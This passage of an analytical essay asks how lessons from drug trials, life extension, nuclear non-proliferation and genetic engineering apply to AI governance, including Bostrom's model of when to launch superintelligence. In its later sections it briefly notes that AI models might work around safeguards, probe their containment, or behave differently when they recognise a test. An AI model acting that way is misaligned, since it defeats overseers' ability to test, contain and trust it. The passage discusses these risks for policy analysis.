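Most candidates also fail. If a drug has a one in ten chance of working that well, releasing it a year earlier would postpone about 410,000 deaths on average. But suppose 170 million people over 65, a fifth of the world's total, take it. The expected benefit disappears if, in the nine cases out of ten where the drug fails, it kills about one user in 370 each year. In a trial of TAME's size, that would mean about 23 deaths over six years on top of about 170 from other causes, and researchers could easily mistake the increase for chance.

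So the daily death toll is a stronger reason to fund trials than to skip them, and it does not by itself justify skipping them. At the higher estimate, TAME would cost $70 million, and if it brought a realistic treatment forward by even a week, it would delay about 80,000 deaths.

### Bostrom's timing of superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this kind of calculation to AI. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because everyone now alive will otherwise die within decades. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would let medicine hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be around 1,400 years.

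If launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone with probability *x*, and otherwise raises average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, the launch raises average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40. This is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that superintelligence would stop ageing. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

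In practice, developers can wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let *p* be the risk today, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, *m*₀ the present yearly death rate and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch. Bostrom's best waiting time is (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)], or zero if that is negative. With a risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives these results:

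| Average years of life left without superintelligence | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 10 | None |
| 40 | 8 months |
| 60 | 4 years |
| 80 | 6.6 years |

The best launch date is therefore earlier for old and sick people than for young people. The last row also shows roughly what would happen if ordinary medicine halved everyone's death rate. Bostrom notes that effective anti-ageing treatments could justify a much later launch, perhaps by decades, because fewer people would die while they waited. This amounts to differential development between two fields, with life extension arriving first so that people can wait longer for AI.

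Bostrom's more detailed models assume that safety research goes fastest once developers have a finished system to study. In these models, the best course is often to move quickly until then and pause for some months or a few years before full release. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

#### The replies

The models include only people alive now. Anyone who also cares about future generations will accept much less risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves it for later work. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that the calculation was "assuming away almost all moral and practical problems" and that people would still quote it in favour of acceleration. Bostrom replied that concern for existing people could be one part of a more complete view,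 and that its implications were worth working out.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the acceleration he finds in the paper abhorrent in present circumstances.

Averaging life-years also gives strange results. By the simple formula, a launch that killed 97% of people and gave the other 3% another 1,400 years each would count as a slight improvement, because the average would be 42 years instead of 40. Bostrom's later models give less weight to very long lives, which makes them more cautious, but they still assume a planner can choose for everybody. Unlike a surgical patient, who can refuse an operation, people who would rather live out their 40 years could not refuse the launch of a superintelligence.

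The most practical objection is that we may not need to gamble on superintelligence to get the benefit. Researchers can already use AI to find drugs and design proteins without building a system far more capable than people. Bostrom doubts that these narrower systems would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments still need long trials. But treatments designed by a superintelligence would also need evidence that they were safe in people, and ageing treatments are among the slowest to test.

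### The three tests

Ageing researchers have used two of the five concepts to describe their own field. They organise trials in phases, and the longevity dividend puts health before longer life. The overhang concept and most of the case for restraint come from outside the field.

The idea of proceeding in stages has changed decisions about life extension. The FDA opened a conditional approval route for dog drugs, and Life Biosciences started with a treatment for the eye that can be switched off. Montana's legislators went in the opposite direction, letting patients buy treatments after the first phase of trials. The 2003 argument for restraint did not include a call for a moratorium, and it did not lead to one.

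No treatment has been shown to slow ageing in people, so nobody can say whether any of these choices lengthened lives or prevented harm. The social harms are even further from being tested. The records of past autocrats suggest that a modest treatment would change little, but a complete cure would matter a great deal in the few countries where only death removes a ruler.

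## How much can the record of other technologies tell us about AI?

The record from biotechnology, nanotechnology and life extension comes from a few episodes, none of which involved a technology that can make plans. Using this record to judge safety concepts for AI means reasoning by analogy, and writers on AI policy disagree about when that works.

### How an analogy should work

A useful analogy names a property of the older technology, explains how that property led to some result, and checks that AI has it too. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, complain that most comparisons never name the property. Someone who calls AI the new printing press might mean that it spreads information widely or that it weakens established authorities, and these suggest different policies. Qadri and colleagues also distinguish what a mechanism makes unavoidable from what depends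 on circumstances. Any printing press could produce thousands of identical copies, but the split in the Catholic Church also depended on translated texts and princes willing to protect the reformers.

The same distinction applies to biology. A gene drive would spread regardless of who was in government, whereas the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA depended partly on few laboratories having the skills at the time.

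People use analogies whether or not they check them. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023) lists 55 for AI, including a brain, an alien, a weapon and the new electricity. Maas describes how they influence what engineers choose to build, which harms researchers study and policymakers notice, and how courts rule. For example, people suing the makers of image generators called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of pictures. Others compared them to an art inspector who only takes measurements, and under that comparison the training would be lawful.

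A metaphor's effect on opinion can be modest. In 2011 Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky found that people who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to favour policing than those who read about it as a "virus", but most of the second group still favoured it. A poor comparison does more damage once it is written into law. Maas's example is the American export limits of the 1990s on "high-performance computers", whose thresholds assumed that computers would improve much more slowly than they did. Maas recommends asking what each metaphor for AI leaves out, and does not try to pick the correct one.

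### RAND's four comparisons

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, compares generative AI with four technologies:

- **Nuclear technology.** Governments limited the spread of weapons mainly by controlling physical things, such as uranium and missiles.
- **The internet.** The US government paid for the early research and then left the standards to private groups. This worked well, but few people at the time saw any danger to life.
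- **Encryption.** The United States restricted exports of strong encryption for about two decades. Determined foreign users got it anyway, American companies lost sales, and the weakened versions made for export left security holes that lasted for years.
- **Genetic engineering.** Scientists kept to the 1974 pause, but the later understanding on embryo editing failed.

Vermeer concludes that rules work better when the people involved agree on the danger, and that objects are much easier to control than knowledge. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that inspectors can track, something like the International Atomic Energy Agency might suit it. If the danger is small, the internet is a better model. If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, Vermeer would rely on shared norms among developers, as in genetic engineering, and warns against repeating the encryption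 controls. Vermeer finds that AI resembles all of these examples in some ways but matches none of them fully.

This is sensible advice, but applying it depends mostly on facts about AI. A reader has to decide how dangerous and how expensive AI is before choosing a precedent, so people who disagree about the danger will choose different ones. The choice also depends on how a field is defined. Vermeer excludes synthetic biology and biological weapons from genetic engineering and classes what remains as not dual-use. If the category included the influenza experiments of 2011, it would be dual-use.

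### Weaknesses in the evidence

The record contains very few cases, and they differ in many ways. Vermeer thinks the 1974 pause succeeded because a small group of researchers kept to technical questions of safety, whereas embryo editing raised ethical questions and involved more people and more money. That is plausible, but the 1974 pause also had a meeting scheduled to end it, and embryo editing had much cheaper tools. Two cases that differ in at least five ways can't show which difference mattered. Anyone planning an AI pause needs to know which one did, because such a pause could copy the fixed end date but not the small group. Agreement between fields adds little evidence, since several of the concepts have a common origin.

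The cases are also a biased sample because they are famous. Vermeer chose these four technologies mainly because influential people already cite them in debates about AI. That is a good way to check popular arguments, but Levy, in *Case Studies*, reports that case-study specialists no longer accept historical importance as a reason for choosing a case, unless they only want to explain that case. The Asilomar meeting is famous because scientists stopped work and then agreed on rules. If scientists in some other field discussed a pause and quietly dropped the idea, few people would remember it, and pauses would look more effective than they are.

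The usual remedy is to include cases where the result did not happen. Levy suggests that someone studying the causes of the First World War should also look at crises from the previous decade that did not lead to a general war. AI Impacts did something similar when it searched for overhangs without starting from a well-known jump.

The record of a technology can't show what would have happened without the rules governing it. In the 1960s President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever had them, and South Africa dismantled its own. Vermeer counts this as an unequivocal success for the rules against their spread. But Kennedy's number may have been too high, and some countries may have gone without the bomb because it was expensive or because an ally protected them. The gap between the forecast and the result therefore doesn't measure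 what the rules achieved.

### What thirty quiet years prove

A record without disasters is weak evidence of safety when disasters would be rare anyway. Suppose an activity carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year. The chance of thirty years without a catastrophe is 0.99^30, or about 74%. If the yearly risk were 0.1%, the chance would be about 97%. Someone who at first thought these two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 43% chance after thirty such years.

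Thirty years without a disaster rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only a yearly risk above about 9.5%. Ruling out a 1% yearly risk would take roughly 300 years without one, and the activity would have to stay the same throughout. Nor does the record show that people were lucky, since a very safe activity would have produced the same record.

The record of other technologies is a poor guide to the risk of disasters that would leave no survivors. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that earlier upheavals, from writing to nuclear weapons and the internet, all became governable in time. But if one of them had killed everyone, nobody would be here to list it, so anyone looking back would see only successes, however large the danger had been. Makrehchi accepts that AI's worst outcomes could break the pattern.

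### How AI differs

| Feature of AI | Contrast with the older fields | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| People can copy a model at once | Making a drug or growing a pathogen takes materials and skill | Harder, because one leak may be enough |
| Models improve within months | Drug trials take years, and the drug stays the same | Harder, because test results soon go out of date |
| A few firms build the strongest models, with huge investment | Many laboratories can edit genes | Easier to find the developers, but harder to persuade them to wait |
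| Training needs large, visible computing plant | Gene editing fits on a laboratory bench | Easier for the newest models, less so for cheaper copies |
| Models can act for themselves | A virus spreads but does not plan | Harder, because a model may work around its safeguards |
| AI can help to make its own safeguards | A virus cannot design a vaccine | Easier if people can check the work |

Private ownership makes the investment a bigger obstacle than it was for nuclear weapons, which governments developed themselves. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, count 51 notable AI models from companies in 2023 and only two from governments. A government can order its own weapons laboratory to stop work, but it has to regulate a company, and the company can lobby against the rule.

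### The case against the comparison

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) reject the most popular precedent for AI, nuclear non-proliferation. They argue that AI has uses throughout the economy and needs no ingredient as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Even a crude first bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. Klyman and Piliero add that a country can run power reactors without making bomb-grade material, so inspectors can watch for that material. There is no similar dividing line between an AI model that helps chemists find medicines and one that helps a terrorist make a toxin.

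A more basic objection to biological and medical comparisons is that AI lacks some of the conditions that safety tools in those fields rely on. Drug trials rely on a pill staying the same after approval, and laboratory containment relies on a virus being unable to plan an escape. AI models can change after approval and can search for weaknesses in their containment. If a tool worked elsewhere because of conditions that AI lacks, its success there is very weak evidence about AI, and its failures may also have had causes that AI doesn't share.

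Even critics of analogies find it hard to avoid them. Horowitz and Kahn, for example, would replace one precedent with two others, the FDA and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

Some lessons also require little similarity between the technologies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and found that many borrowed a concept or a warning from nuclear history without proposing to copy its institutions. In 1946, for instance, the United States offered to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the offer as a way to preserve the American lead. A country that is behind in AI could refuse an agreement for the same reason, even though chips are very different from uranium. The warning requires only that one side is ahead and that the proposal would preserve its lead.

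### What a failure under easier conditions shows

The best reply to the critics relies on ranking cases by difficulty, which doesn't require them to resemble each other closely. If a concept fails under easier conditions, it deserves less trust under harder ones. Levy calls this the inverse of the "Sinatra inference", after the song about New York: "if I cannot make it there, I cannot make it anywhere".

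When a safety tool is tried under easy conditions, a failure is much more informative than a success. Suppose a sound tool works 95% of the time under those conditions and an unsound one works 60% of the time. Someone who starts out 50% confident that a tool is sound should drop to 11% after one failure, but rise only to 61% after one success. The 1974 pause was an easy case, so its success is weak support for an AI pause that could cost companies billions.

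The dispute over influenza research is a clearer warning. Lipsitch and Fouchier disagreed enormously about the risk from a familiar family of viruses, even though they could consult records of laboratory accidents. Precise estimates of an AI model's danger made before it is trained deserve little trust, because the record is much shorter and because developers, who can often forecast a model's average performance, can't infer from that what people will do with it.

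The reply works only if the older case was easier in whatever respect caused the failure. Restraint on embryo editing looks easier than restraint on AI, but it broke down because one researcher with cheap tools went ahead. Nobody can train a leading AI model alone with cheap tools, so the breakdown is weak evidence that an AI pause would fail for the same reason.

### Where AI is the easier case

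Hardware is the clearest exception. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. DNA production, by contrast, is becoming less concentrated. Seifert, Iftekhar and Duforest (2023) warn in *Existential threats beyond the bomb* that benchtop machines let laboratories print DNA without a commercial supplier, which makes misuse harder to spot. Gaps in the screening of DNA orders therefore don't show that controls on AI chips must fail.

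Chip controls also have gaps. Horowitz and Kahn cite reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips into China, and they expect Chinese companies to learn to make similar chips. Hatz notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. Klyman and Piliero point out that many models only one generation behind the best are free to download. Hardware controls are therefore better suited to delaying the spread of a new ability than to preventing it.

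The small number of leading developers would also make a compulsory register, like the French one for nanomaterials, easier to run for AI.

Testing is easier too, as long as a model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test. Small failures are frequent enough to study. Some works in Hatz's review recommend reporting systems like those in aviation and nuclear power, where investigators learn from minor incidents and near misses. With such a system, AI researchers could see how failures begin without waiting decades for a rare disaster.

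AI's ability to work on its own safeguards has no precedent in the other fields. Biologists did little safety research during the 1974 pause, whereas AI systems might do a great deal in a pause of the same length. But they could also speed up work on the next, more dangerous model, and an untrustworthy model would be a poor judge of its own safety. The benefit therefore depends on whether people can check the work. They can often check a software repair by running the original attack again, but nobody has an equally simple way to check whether a model is honest.
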